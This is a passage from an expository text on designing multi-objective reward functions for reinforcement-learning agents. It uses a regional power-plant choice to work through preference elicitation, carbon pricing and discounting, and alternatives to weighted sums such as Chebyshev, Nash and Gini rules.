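One experiment tested for anchoring in trade-off questions by changing which attribute people adjusted. The 336 participants, from six European countries, compared apartments that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. In one version, they improved their most important attribute from its worst level until the gain made up for a full swing, the difference between the worst and best levels, in another attribute. In the other version, they improved each of the other attributes until the gain made up for a full swing in the least important one.

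If people stop adjusting too soon, these versions should produce opposite errors. Suppose rent matters most and commuting comes second. Someone who accepts too small a cut in rent in place of the best commute makes commuting look less valuable than it is. But someone who accepts too small an improvement in the commute in place of the shortest walk to the shops makes commuting look more valuable. The average weights moved as expected:

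| Attribute, by each person's own ranking | Adjusting the most important | Comparing with the least important |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

In the first column, the middle attribute is worth 46% as much as the most important one, compared with 60% in the second, so the analyst's choice of question changes their relative value by nearly a third. For one participant, the weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.655 between the two versions.

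Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers. This gave a weight of about 0.30, between the weights fitted to each set separately. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, and it may be, but fitting both sets of answers together would be expected to give an intermediate weight anyway. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment can't show that the combined estimate is closer to them.

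### Fitting weights to comparisons

Instead of asking for scores or amounts, a designer can show people pairs of outcomes and ask which they prefer. An official who prefers wind to coal is saying that

60 − 0.02p − 0.02h > 100 − 0.5p

where p is the carbon price in dollars per tonne and h is the price of a household in thousands of dollars. This simplifies to 0.48p − 0.02h > 40. At $100,000 a household, it rules out every carbon price up to $87.50. If the official also prefers wind to hydro, then 0.03p + 0.38h > 30, which rules out household prices below about $72,000 when carbon is $87.50 a tonne. Each answer draws a straight line through the possible pairs of prices and eliminates everything on one side.

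With more terms, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Shi and Knox use this to fit weights once they have chosen the reward terms. They write the difference between the two outcomes as a list of numbers, **q**, scaled to length 1. Preferring the first outcome means that **q** · **w** ≥ 0, and preferring the second reverses the sign. The procedure is:

1. Start with a box containing every set of weights under consideration.
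2. Find a central point in the region that is still possible.
3. Invent two outcomes for which the dividing plane passes through that point.
4. Ask which is better, and discard the weights on the wrong side.
5. Repeat until the region is small enough.

If the cut is near the centre, either answer eliminates a substantial part of the region. The outcomes don't have to be achievable, so the designer can ask about the most informative pair and round the figures to make them easier to read.

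The number of questions grows as O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε, n is the number of terms, R is the size of the starting box and ε is the acceptable error in the weights. For three terms, a box of size 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 300 and n log₂ κ is about 25. Reducing the error to 0.001 adds only about 10 to that figure. The actual number of questions may differ from these figures because O notation leaves out a constant multiplier.

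Shi and Knox say their method guarantees a set of answers with no conflicts. It does, because every question divides the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever way the person answers. For the same reason, the method can't detect mistakes. Suppose the official's true prices are the $167 and $160,000 from the swing example, but the official mistakenly picks coal over wind. At that household price, the answer permanently eliminates every carbon price above $90, including the true one, and no later answer will reveal the error. Given how much answers shifted in Sun and colleagues' experiment, people seem unlikely to be perfectly consistent. Shi and Knox haven't tested the procedure on people.

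A common alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, allows for mistakes. It assumes that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards that the person's true weights would give the two outcomes. When the rewards are close, the choice is almost a coin toss, and when they are far apart, the person nearly always picks the better outcome. A surprising answer then makes some weights less likely without eliminating them, and later answers can correct it.

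### Comparing imagined outcomes

Many systems that learn from preferences repeatedly train an agent and have people compare what it did. This is impractical if the agent builds power plants. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method for designing the reward without running the agent.

In the first stage, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They agree on a small set of measurable terms, write code for each and guess the range of its values. In the second stage, the method generates outcomes by picking random values within those ranges. It looks for the pair of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far, asks which is better and updates the weights. The outcomes in a pair differ on at most two terms, which should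 make them easier to compare.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. They measured how closely each learned reward agreed with a known "true" reward in ranking 500 recorded runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In one test, a language model read a realistic description of the aims and answered the comparison questions. The alternative was to have a language model write a reward function directly from the same description. The insulin results were:

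| True reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Prioritises treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |

EARS did better in most of the other tests too, though it did worse on one of the traffic rewards.

The remaining tests used answers computed from the true reward, either 1,000 without errors or 2,000 with errors. No human answered questions in any of the experiments, and few officials would be willing to answer a thousand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. They also didn't train agents on the learned rewards, because training takes a lot of resources. A reward can rank 500 recorded runs well and still score a plan that appears in none of them too highly, and an agent searching for the highest score might find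 that plan.

### Treating written weights as evidence

All these methods end with a set of weights that the agent then takes literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), in which the agent treats the written weights as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If **w̃** is the written set of weights and **w*** the true one, then

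P(**w̃** | **w***) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is how good the behaviour produced by **w̃** is according to **w***, in the situation the designer had in mind, and β is how reliable the designer is. The agent works backwards with Bayes' rule to find which true weights are likely.

Suppose a designer looks at the three original power plans and sets prices of $50 per tonne of carbon and $50,000 per household, which selects coal. With the same household price, any carbon price from zero to about $66 would also have selected coal. The agent should therefore conclude that coal was probably the right choice among those plans, but it has learned little about whether a tonne of carbon is worth $20 or $60. If adding a new plan makes the choice depend on that difference, the agent has a reason to ask the designer.

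The approach is most useful for harms the designer never considered. None of the three plans pollutes a river, so the designer gave river pollution a weight of zero. That weight is almost no evidence of how much pollution matters. The agent therefore remains uncertain about a new plan that would pollute a river, and if it is cautious, it avoids the plan. In the main demonstration by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated robot avoids lava that was absent from the environment its designer had in mind.

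The agent still needs a measurement that would detect the pollution. It also needs information about which situations the designer considered. An extremely cautious agent would also reject new situations that are harmless or beneficial.

### When people disagree

The discussion so far assumes one official with one set of values. When many people have a say, averaging their weights can select a plan that none of them ranked first.

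Suppose ten residents all value a household at $50,000. Nine of them value a tonne of carbon at $50 and prefer coal, while the tenth values it at $1,000 and prefers wind. At the average carbon price of $145, hydro scores highest although it is no resident's first choice, with 62.8 against 56.1 for wind and 27.5 for coal.

This result is defensible because hydro is everyone's second choice. Also, since scores are linear in the prices, the plan that wins at the average price has the highest average score across the ten residents. But averaging gives extreme answers a lot of influence, including insincere ones. If the tenth resident claimed to value carbon at $3,300 a tonne, the average would rise to $375 and wind would win.

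The average also depends on whether the authority writes the exchange rate in dollars per tonne or in tonnes per $1M. Nine residents would accept 20,000 tonnes of emissions for $1M, and the tenth would accept 1,000. The average is 18,100 tonnes, or about $55 a tonne, so coal wins even though the residents' values haven't changed. The median is $50 a tonne either way, but the tenth resident's view then has no effect.

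*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that groups people with similar weights instead of averaging everyone together. Each person compares two courses of action and says which better serves each value, such as safety or comfort, and which they prefer overall. From these answers, the method learns one shared measure of each value and several sets of weights. It repeatedly assigns each person to the set that best predicts their choices, then adjusts the weights and measures to fit. It also trains a policy that can follow any group's weights, and collects more comparisons based on what that policy does. In the power example, it should find one group at $50 a tonne and another at $1,000, instead of a single price of $145 that matches nobody's view.

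The researchers tested it on two small simulated tasks against an earlier algorithm that doesn't learn groups. In a firefighting task with 15 simulated agents, the groups' weights correctly predicted 96.8% of the agents' overall preferences, compared with 92.2% for the earlier algorithm. In a driving task with 28 agents, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%, respectively.

These synthetic tests suit the method because the researchers built in the structure it had to recover, giving every simulated agent fixed weights and the same understanding of each value. Real people may not have stable weights, as the experiments on ranges and anchoring suggest, and they may disagree about what counts as safe or fair as well as how much safety and fairness matter.

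Separate policies for separate groups make sense for something like a personal assistant, which can treat each user differently. But the region is building only one plant, so the authority would still have to decide how much each group's weights should count.

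## Setting weights from prices: the social cost of carbon

A designer can set the carbon penalty using economists' estimates of the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, instead of combining residents' conflicting views on the price of carbon. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. If the reward counts income in dollars with a weight of 1, the designer can use this figure directly as the penalty per tonne. It doesn't depend on which plans are available, so it avoids the range problem that affects swing weights.

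### How economists build the estimate

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main US environmental regulator, describes the method in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Project the world's population, income and emissions to 2300.
2. Run a climate model with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide, and record the difference in temperature and sea level each year.
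3. Convert each year's difference into money, counting effects such as deaths from heat, crop losses, energy bills and coastal flooding.
4. Discount each year's damage back to the year of the emission, add up the results and divide by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

The EPA repeats this with many randomly drawn inputs and averages the results from three damage models. Its central value per tonne is $190 for emissions in 2020, $230 for 2030 and $310 for 2050.

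The EPA thinks these figures are probably too low, because the models leave out most damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and climate tipping points, and so count it as zero. Estimates can differ greatly depending on which harms a model covers. For damage that physically occurs inside the United States, two of the models put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2030 at $14 and $16. Another EPA model, which covers more than 20 kinds of harm, puts it at $37 for the 48 contiguous states.

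### A price for one tonne, applied to billions

The social cost of carbon measures the damage from emitting one more tonne on top of a projected path of emissions, so it can mislead when a plan changes the path itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next tonne does $190 of damage and that every 100 billion tonnes cut from the world's future emissions lowers that figure by $20. A plan that cuts 500 billion tonnes would lower it to $90, so the average tonne avoided is worth $140 and the whole cut is worth $70 trillion. An agent that multiplied 500 billion by $190 would value the cut at $95 trillion and might spend far too much on it. The same agent would underestimate the damage from a plan that added 500 billion tonnes. A fixed price is fine for the regional authority, because the coal plant's 500,000 tonnes would change the price by only about a hundredth of a cent. It's less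 suitable for an agent like the one in GCAM-Gym, which sets carbon prices for the whole world.

National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) criticizes the EPA for tripling the estimated damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the emissions in the government's previous analysis. The objection has some merit, because a tonne added to a smaller total should usually do less damage. But the price also depends on the damage models and the discount rate, and the EPA changed both.

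### Discounting as a weight on later harms

A discount rate determines how much weight a harm gets based on when it occurs, and over a century a small difference in the rate changes that weight greatly. The table also gives the equivalent discount factor γ for an agent that takes one step a year.

| Yearly rate | Equivalent γ | Value today of $1,000 of harm in 100 years | EPA value for a tonne emitted in 2020 |
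|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.985 | $226 | $340 |
| 2% | 0.980 | $138 | $190 |
| 2.5% | 0.976 | $85 | $120 |
| 3% | 0.971 | $52 | – |
| 5.3% | 0.95 | $6 | – |
| 7% | 0.935 | $1.15 | – |

(The EPA's rates are starting points that decline over time, so its prices don't follow exactly from the third column.)

Part of the choice of rate is ethical. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK's finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) divide the ministry's current 3.5% rate into 0.5% for valuing the present over the future as such, 2% because people will be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. They recommend 3% instead, partly because they expect slower growth. The current rate falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, according to HM Treasury, and the recommended rate would fall to 2.5% and 2.25% at the same points.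 Harm of £1,000 in a century is worth about £51 today under the current schedule and would be worth about £78 under the recommended one.

Freeman and Groom want the discount rate to reflect only timing and risk. If nature becomes scarcer, they would raise its price over time, by default at the rate of income growth. With 1.5% growth and a 3% discount rate, £1,000 of damage to an ecosystem in 30 years would then count as £644 today, compared with £412 at a constant price.

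A learning agent also has its own discount factor, γ, which designers often choose to make training faster or more stable, not as a judgement about future generations. Suppose an agent plans from 2030 in yearly steps, with γ at 0.95, and pays the EPA's $310 for a tonne emitted in 2050. Discounted to 2030, that penalty is $111, whereas a discount rate of 2% would make it $209. The trade-off between income and emissions within 2050 is still correct, because γ shrinks both by the same proportion. But γ distorts choices between years, so the agent will refuse to spend $150 in 2030 to avoid a tonne in 2050, even though that would be worthwhile at 2%.

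The effect is larger if the reward charges for damage when it happens instead of when the agent emits the carbon. Then only γ discounts the damage, and the reward omits any damage after the last step. Charging the social cost of carbon at the time of emission avoids this problem because the price already includes damage up to 2300.

### The US price across four administrations

US agencies began using the social cost of carbon regularly after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the transport department had wrongly ignored the benefit of lower emissions when setting fuel economy rules. The court acknowledged that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero".

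The Obama administration's central figure for a tonne emitted in 2020 was about $42. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates. Its estimates in a 2019 power plant rule were $1 at a 7% rate and $8 at 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Biden administration returned to the Obama figure, adjusted for inflation to $51, and EPA (2024) compares that figure with its new value of $190.

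This last increase is only partly due to better science. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the Biden administration's first estimate was $89 at a 2.5% discount rate. The EPA's new method gives $140 at the same starting rate and $230 at a starting rate of 2%. Lowering the discount rate by half a percentage point therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise from $89 to $230.

With households priced at $50,000, the authority switches from coal to hydro at a carbon price of about $67 a tonne, and from hydro to wind at about $367. The dollar figures in the table come from different years and are not adjusted for inflation.

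| Source of the carbon price | Price per tonne | Coal | Hydro | Wind with storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price | $0 | **100** | 70 | 59 |
| First Trump administration, 3% rate | $8 | **96** | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Obama administration | $42 | **79** | 67.9 | 58.2 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | $51 | **74.5** | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| EPA, 2023, 2% rate | $190 | 5 | **60.5** | 55.2 |
| EPA, 2023, 1.5% rate | $340 | −70 | **53** | 52.2 |

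The row with no price is closest to current US practice. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the government's shared estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as statutes plainly require. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) expected that agencies would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He told them not to convert tonnes of emissions into dollars even where court rulings require them to count the tonnes.

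Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great, and that comparing speculative dollar figures with firmer ones would mislead the public. The spread from $120 to $340 shows that the uncertainty is real. A human regulator could respond by listing the tonnes beside the money total and using judgement, but an agent that maximises one number can't.

In June 2025, the EPA proposed repealing its carbon limits for power plants. The accompanying analysis put no money value on climate damage, Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, estimated that the repeal would cost society a net $128.9 billion by 2050 from health effects and power-sector finances, before counting climate damage. The EPA finalised the repeal in September 2026,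 Law360 reported in *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. The environmental group NRDC has sued to stop it, according to *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, by NRDC staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026).

Similar choices about what to count affected the rules for cars and trucks. In 2024, the EPA found that its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles would bring net benefits. It repealed them in February 2026, and three of the four scenarios in its new analysis showed net benefits from the repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the two analyses are hard to compare directly, and that the 2026 analysis left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

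### Prices that come from a target

The UK government values carbon in its appraisals at the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet its climate targets, rather than at the social cost of carbon. The current value is £273 for a tonne emitted in 2025, rising to £398 in 2050, with a range of 50% either side (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Carbon valuation*, 2025). At $1.30 to the pound, the 2025 value is about $355, compared with the EPA's central value of $210 for the same year (Cost of Carbon Project, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*).

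The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) explains the calculation. Officials took the median 2040 carbon price, £326, from published scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little overshoot. They then calculated the values for earlier and later years by assuming growth of 1.5% a year. They preferred this to a damage-based price because it relies less on uncertain estimates of harm and fits the legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. But costs in 2040 are uncertain too. The government's own model gave a 2040 price of £576, which would have raised the whole series by more than three quarters.

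The social cost of carbon measures the damage from a tonne of emissions, while a target-based price measures the cost of meeting an emissions target. The EPA warns that the second is not a measure of damage, though it can help to find the cheapest way to meet the target. If someone invents a cheaper way to capture carbon, the target-based price should fall, although a tonne does as much harm as before. The two prices match only if, at the target, cutting one more tonne would cost as much as the damage it prevents. Some algorithms find a target-based price by raising a penalty until the agent meets a limit, as a later section explains.

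In the power example, hydro narrowly outscores wind at the central UK value, by 52.3 to 51.9. At the top of the range, about $532 a tonne, wind outscores hydro by 48.4 to 43.4. Argus Media reports government modelling that puts UK carbon market prices at £22 to £47 a tonne in 2026, or about $29 to $61. If the authority used any price in that range instead, coal would score highest.

### Pricing harm to people

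Economists often value safety by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Regulators can use figures like this to price pollution. In 2024, the EPA valued the long-term health gains from proposed limits on new power plant turbines at up to $670 million, but gave no such figure in the final rule, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The agency also declined to "quantify or monetize" health effects when it repealed stricter limits on toxic emissions from coal plants in 2026, as Inside Climate News reported in *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*.

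Displacement is harder to price this way, because the price depends heavily on whether households are asked what they would pay to stay or what they would accept to leave. A family with $15,000 in savings may be unable to pay more than that to keep its home, yet might refuse $150,000 to leave. With carbon at $190 a tonne, the authority switches from hydro to wind when displacement is priced at about $64,000 a household, so it would build the reservoir if it used the lower figure and the wind farm if it used the higher one.

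Willingness to pay also depends on income. Some analysts correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's gains and losses by

(average income / person's income)^ε

where ε measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which gives someone on half the average income a weight of 2.4. If the displaced households all have half the region's average income, $50,000 becomes about $119,000, and at $190 a tonne the choice moves from hydro to wind.

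This correction makes sense if $50,000 is what these households would pay to stay. If the authority instead chose one price for every household, rich or poor, that price is already higher than what poor households would pay, and the weight may correct for their lower income a second time.

The EPA's carbon price has no distributional weights, so a dollar of damage to a poor farmer counts the same as a dollar of damage to a millionaire. Freeman and Groom say that UK officials use such weights inconsistently, and recommend applying them routinely. They also recommend setting aversion to inequality at 1.25, both among people today and between generations. Raising this number gives poor people today more weight, but it raises the discount rate, because future people will probably be richer. With growth of 1.5% a year, going from 1 to 1.25 adds nearly 0.4 percentage points to the rate. A planner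 who cares more about inequality may therefore give more weight to the families under the reservoir and less to climate damage in the next century.

### Should some harms have no price?

Many people object to pricing harms at all, because they think that forcing a family out of its home violates a right and that pricing that harm implies anyone who gains enough may do it. Others object that money can't replace certain things. Freeman and Groom accept a version of this objection. They say that irreversible harms, and losses for which there is no substitute, need other methods of valuation. For extinction, they suggest methods that value keeping options open.

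The usual reply is that every choice implies a price anyway. Suppose the authority accepts $190 a tonne but refuses to put a price on displacing a household. Before displacement is counted, hydro is worth $24.3M more than wind, but it displaces 380 more households. Building the reservoir therefore implies a price below about $64,000 per displaced household, and building the wind farm implies a higher one. An explicit price at least lets the families see the figure and contest it. The Regulatory Policy Committee also argues that common carbon values stop government departments from implicitly valuing emissions differently.

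This reply shows that a choice is consistent with some prices and not others, but not that a price was the reason for it. An authority that never moves a family without its consent would turn down the reservoir for $24.3M and also for $1 billion. No finite price describes that rule, and calling the price infinite only restates it. The authority could also reasonably treat a village with an ancient burial ground differently from a row of holiday homes.

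The reply is stronger against someone designing a weighted-sum reward. Officials can judge each case as it comes, but the designer has to fix a number before knowing which choices the agent will face, and the agent will apply that number to all of them. If the authority regards consent as a right, it should give the agent a limit instead of a penalty.

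## Outcomes that no choice of weights can produce

Even when the reward penalises every harm, some reasonable plans never score highest, whatever the weights. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. It starts in A and has three time steps before it must recharge. A ride within either neighbourhood takes one step, and so does driving empty from one to the other. The taxi can therefore complete three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B. These outcomes can be written as (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with rides in A first.

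Suppose a ride in A has weight w and a ride in B has weight 1 − w. The outcomes (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then score 3w, 1 and 2(1 − w). At w = 0.4, the first and third both score 1.2, and at any other w, one of them scores more. Since (1, 1) always scores 1, it is never the best outcome. An operator who wants both neighbourhoods to get a ride can't achieve this by adjusting the weights.

On a chart with rides in A along one axis and rides in B along the other, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and changing the weights tilts that line. The agent in effect slides the line outwards and picks the last outcome it touches. Because (1, 1) lies inside the line joining (3, 0) and (0, 2), the sliding line always touches one of those two last, so the agent never picks (1, 1). In general, a weighted sum can select only points on the convex hull of the Pareto front, the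 shape a string would make if pulled tight around the points.

The power authority could face the same problem. Suppose a gas plant would earn $75M, emit 280 kilotonnes and displace ten households. None of the three original plans dominates it. But the average of coal and wind is $80M, 260 kilotonnes and ten households, which is better than gas on the first two counts and equal on the third. At any positive prices that average outscores gas, so coal or wind must outscore it too. The authority might still want the gas plant, because it can't manage on wind's $60M or defend coal's 500 kilotonnes.

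### How much a weighted sum misses

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, measured the gap in simulated robot planning. In their simplest problem, a robot must pass two obstacles, and a shorter path takes it closer to them. They drew 200 random sets of weights, found the best path for each, and counted the distinct trade-offs that resulted. They repeated this with a weighted maximum, a rule explained below.

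| Planning problem | Trade-offs found by weighted sum | Trade-offs found by weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Path past two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Car sharing a road with a human driver | 22 | 29 |
| Path through a network, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Path through a network, closest approach to obstacles | 6 | 10 |

In the first problem, the weighted sum found many paths between the obstacles but few around them. Trying more weights would not have helped, because no weights select the missing paths. However, the number of paths found doesn't show that anyone would want the missing ones. The practical loss looks small in the driving problem, where the weighted sum's solutions matched or beat 95% of the space of possible outcomes, compared with 97% for the weighted maximum.

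The gap doesn't arise when every cost is a continuous, convex function of the plan, which roughly means that a blend of two plans never has a higher cost than the average of the two. Obstacles violate this condition because a path halfway between one that passes to the left of an obstacle and one that passes to the right would hit it. Indivisible projects violate it too. If the authority could build half a coal plant and half a wind farm, with half the income and harm of each, it would have no reason to want the gas plant.

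### Tossing a coin between the extremes

The main reply to the taxi example is that the agent can randomise. If the taxi works only in A on 40% of its runs and only in B on the other 60%, it averages 1.2 rides in each neighbourhood, which is better for both than the (1, 1) it gets by splitting every run. But the designer has to choose these odds separately from the weights, because at w = 0.4 every mixture scores 1.2, and at any other weight working in only one neighbourhood scores highest.

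On each run, one neighbourhood still gets nothing. Whether that matters depends on whether the operator scores the average outcome or averages the scores of individual outcomes, a distinction made in the first section. Suppose the operator scores balance by multiplying the two numbers of rides and taking the square root. The average outcome of the coin toss, (1.2, 1.2), scores 1.2, but every run scores 0, so the average score is 0. Splitting each run between the neighbourhoods scores 1 by either method. Peng and colleagues think that scoring the average outcome makes sense for decisions that repeat, but they design their method for someone who cares about each run.

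A coin toss between coal and wind has expected emissions of 260 kilotonnes, but because the authority is building only one plant, the region would get either 500 or 20. Someone could defend the toss as fair because it gives each side a chance, but it would not produce the moderate emissions and income that made gas attractive.

### Rules that can choose a compromise

Other scoring rules can select (1, 1) directly. In the table, r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of rides in A and B.

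| Rule | Formula for the taxi | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | r₁/2 + r₂/2 | **1.5** | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted maximum (lowest wins) | the larger of (3 − r₁)/3 and (2 − r₂)/2 | 1 | **0.67** | 1 |
| Product, or Nash welfare | r₁·r₂, or its square root | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Generalised Gini | 3 × the smaller number + 1 × the larger | 3 | **4** | 2 |
| Thresholds | rides in each neighbourhood, counting at most one | 1 | **2** | 1 |

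**Weighted maximum.** This rule, also called Chebyshev scalarisation, measures how far each term falls short of the best value z that it could reach, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

max over i of wᵢ·|zᵢ − rᵢ|

For any point on the Pareto front, some choice of weights will make the weighted maximum select it, provided a small term is added to break ties. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested this rule in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* on a standard problem in which a submarine chooses among ten treasures, with the more valuable ones further away. The front curves inwards, so a weighted sum can select only the nearest treasure or the most valuable one. The authors measured the area of outcomes that each rule's solutions dominate, which was 762 for the weighted sum and 938 for the weighted maximum.

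The rule's weakness is that it considers only each plan's worst shortfall. If the authority divides each shortfall by the range across the plans, gas scores 0.625 because of its low income, and the other three plans score 1. Gas would still score 0.625 if it displaced 200 households instead of ten. The result also depends on the best and worst values in the comparison, as the scaled terms did in an earlier section.

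The rule can also be slow to compute. Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the best path through a network under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A search that stored at most 50 partial paths to each point came within 0.1% of the best score, but took about 250 times as long as a standard shortest-path algorithm. It still finished in under three seconds, and adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut that to under half a second.

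**Product and Nash welfare.** Nash welfare multiplies the n terms and takes the nth root of their product, (r₁·r₂·…·rₙ)^(1/n). When outcomes are certain, it ranks them in the same order as the plain product. Changing the units of one term multiplies every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Moving a term's zero point can change the ranking, and two penalties entered as negative numbers would multiply to a positive score.

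To include emissions in a product, the authority would have to count the kilotonnes below some ceiling as a benefit. Suppose it multiplies income by that number and leaves out households. With a ceiling of 600 kilotonnes, wind beats coal by 34,800 to 10,000. With a ceiling of 2,000, coal beats wind by 150,000 to 118,800. The designer no longer sets a carbon price, but choosing the ceiling has much the same effect and is less visible.

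**Generalised Gini.** This rule sorts the terms from worst to best before weighting them:

ω₁·r₍₁₎ + ω₂·r₍₂₎ + … + ωₙ·r₍ₙ₎, with ω₁ ≥ ω₂ ≥ … ≥ ωₙ

Here r₍₁₎ is the smallest term, so the largest weight goes to whoever is worst off. In the taxi example, (1, 1) scores highest whenever the weight on the worse-served neighbourhood is more than twice the weight on the other. If all the weight goes to the worst-off, the rule becomes "maximise the minimum", under which (1, 1) and (1, 5) are equally good.

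In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) use a related test that needs no weights. They compare the smallest term, then the sum of the two smallest, and so on up to the total. One outcome beats another if it is at least as high on every sum and higher on at least one. By this test (5, 3) beats (8, 0), but (3, 4) doesn't, because its total is lower. The test therefore leaves a set of acceptable policies, and someone still has to choose among them.

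Sorting makes sense only if the terms are comparable and interchangeable, such as the number of rides in each neighbourhood or the income of each household. The authority can't sort dollars, tonnes and homes from smallest to largest without converting them to a common scale.

**Thresholds.** A designer can set a target cᵢ for each term and give no credit beyond it, scoring the term as min(rᵢ, cᵢ). Van Moffaert and colleagues mention a version that ranks the aims by priority and sets minimum levels for some. If the authority requires at least $70M, at most 300 kilotonnes and at most 50 displaced households, gas is the only plan that passes. But a pass-or-fail test scores 301 kilotonnes the same as 500 and gives the agent no reason to go below 300. A later section covers such limits.

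### Why these rules need a memory

The Bellman equation works for a weighted sum because past rewards add the same amount to the score of every option, so the agent can ignore them. Under a non-linear rule, past rewards can change which option is best.

Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose score is the product of two totals and which has earned (0, 10) so far. It can now earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If only future rewards count, the first option scores 1 and the second 0. With past rewards included, the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), which score 11 and 100, so the agent should take the second. The taxi must also take its past into account. In neighbourhood A, it should accept a ride if it hasn't yet served A and leave if it has, so its location alone doesn't determine the right action.

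Peng and colleagues restore step-by-step planning by adding the running totals to the description of the situation. Leaving out discounting, the value of being in situation s, with totals **R** and t steps left, is

V(s, **R**, t) = max over actions of E[V(s′, **R** + **r**, t − 1)]

where s′ is the next situation, **r** is the list of rewards from this step, and V(s, **R**, 0) is the scoring rule applied to the final totals.

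This adds many cases. If an agent makes 20 decisions, earns at most 1 on each term per decision, and rounds its totals down to the nearest tenth, there are about 8 million possible combinations of three totals and 1.6 billion of four. The agent may need a separate value for each combination in every situation. Peng and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal result in reasonable time only when the number of terms is fixed and the scoring rule is smooth, which excludes a pass-or-fail threshold. The learning method of Van Moffaert and colleagues avoids this extra computation by applying the weighted maximum only to expected future rewards, so it can make the mistake in the example.

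### A tax planner trained on equality times productivity

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated government, the planner, on a non-linear objective. Four workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The most skilled worker earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled earns 11.3. Each worker learns by trial and error to earn coins without too much labour. In each of ten tax periods, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learn together, because a change in tax rates changes how much work is worth doing.

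The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − G·N/(N − 1)

where G is the Gini coefficient of the workers' coins and N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if everyone owns the same amount and 0 if one worker owns everything. At each step, the reward is the change in this score since the last step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting one, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the non-linear rule. The planner needs no separate memory because it can see how many coins each worker has.

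Compared with a free market without taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of equality and productivity rose by about 31%. With the same gain in equality, the planner's policy would have yielded a higher product than the free market as long as productivity fell by less than 32%.

Multiplying out the formula shows whose coins count. With four workers ranked from poorest to richest, equality times productivity equals

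2·x₁ + 1.33·x₂ + 0.67·x₃ + 0·x₄

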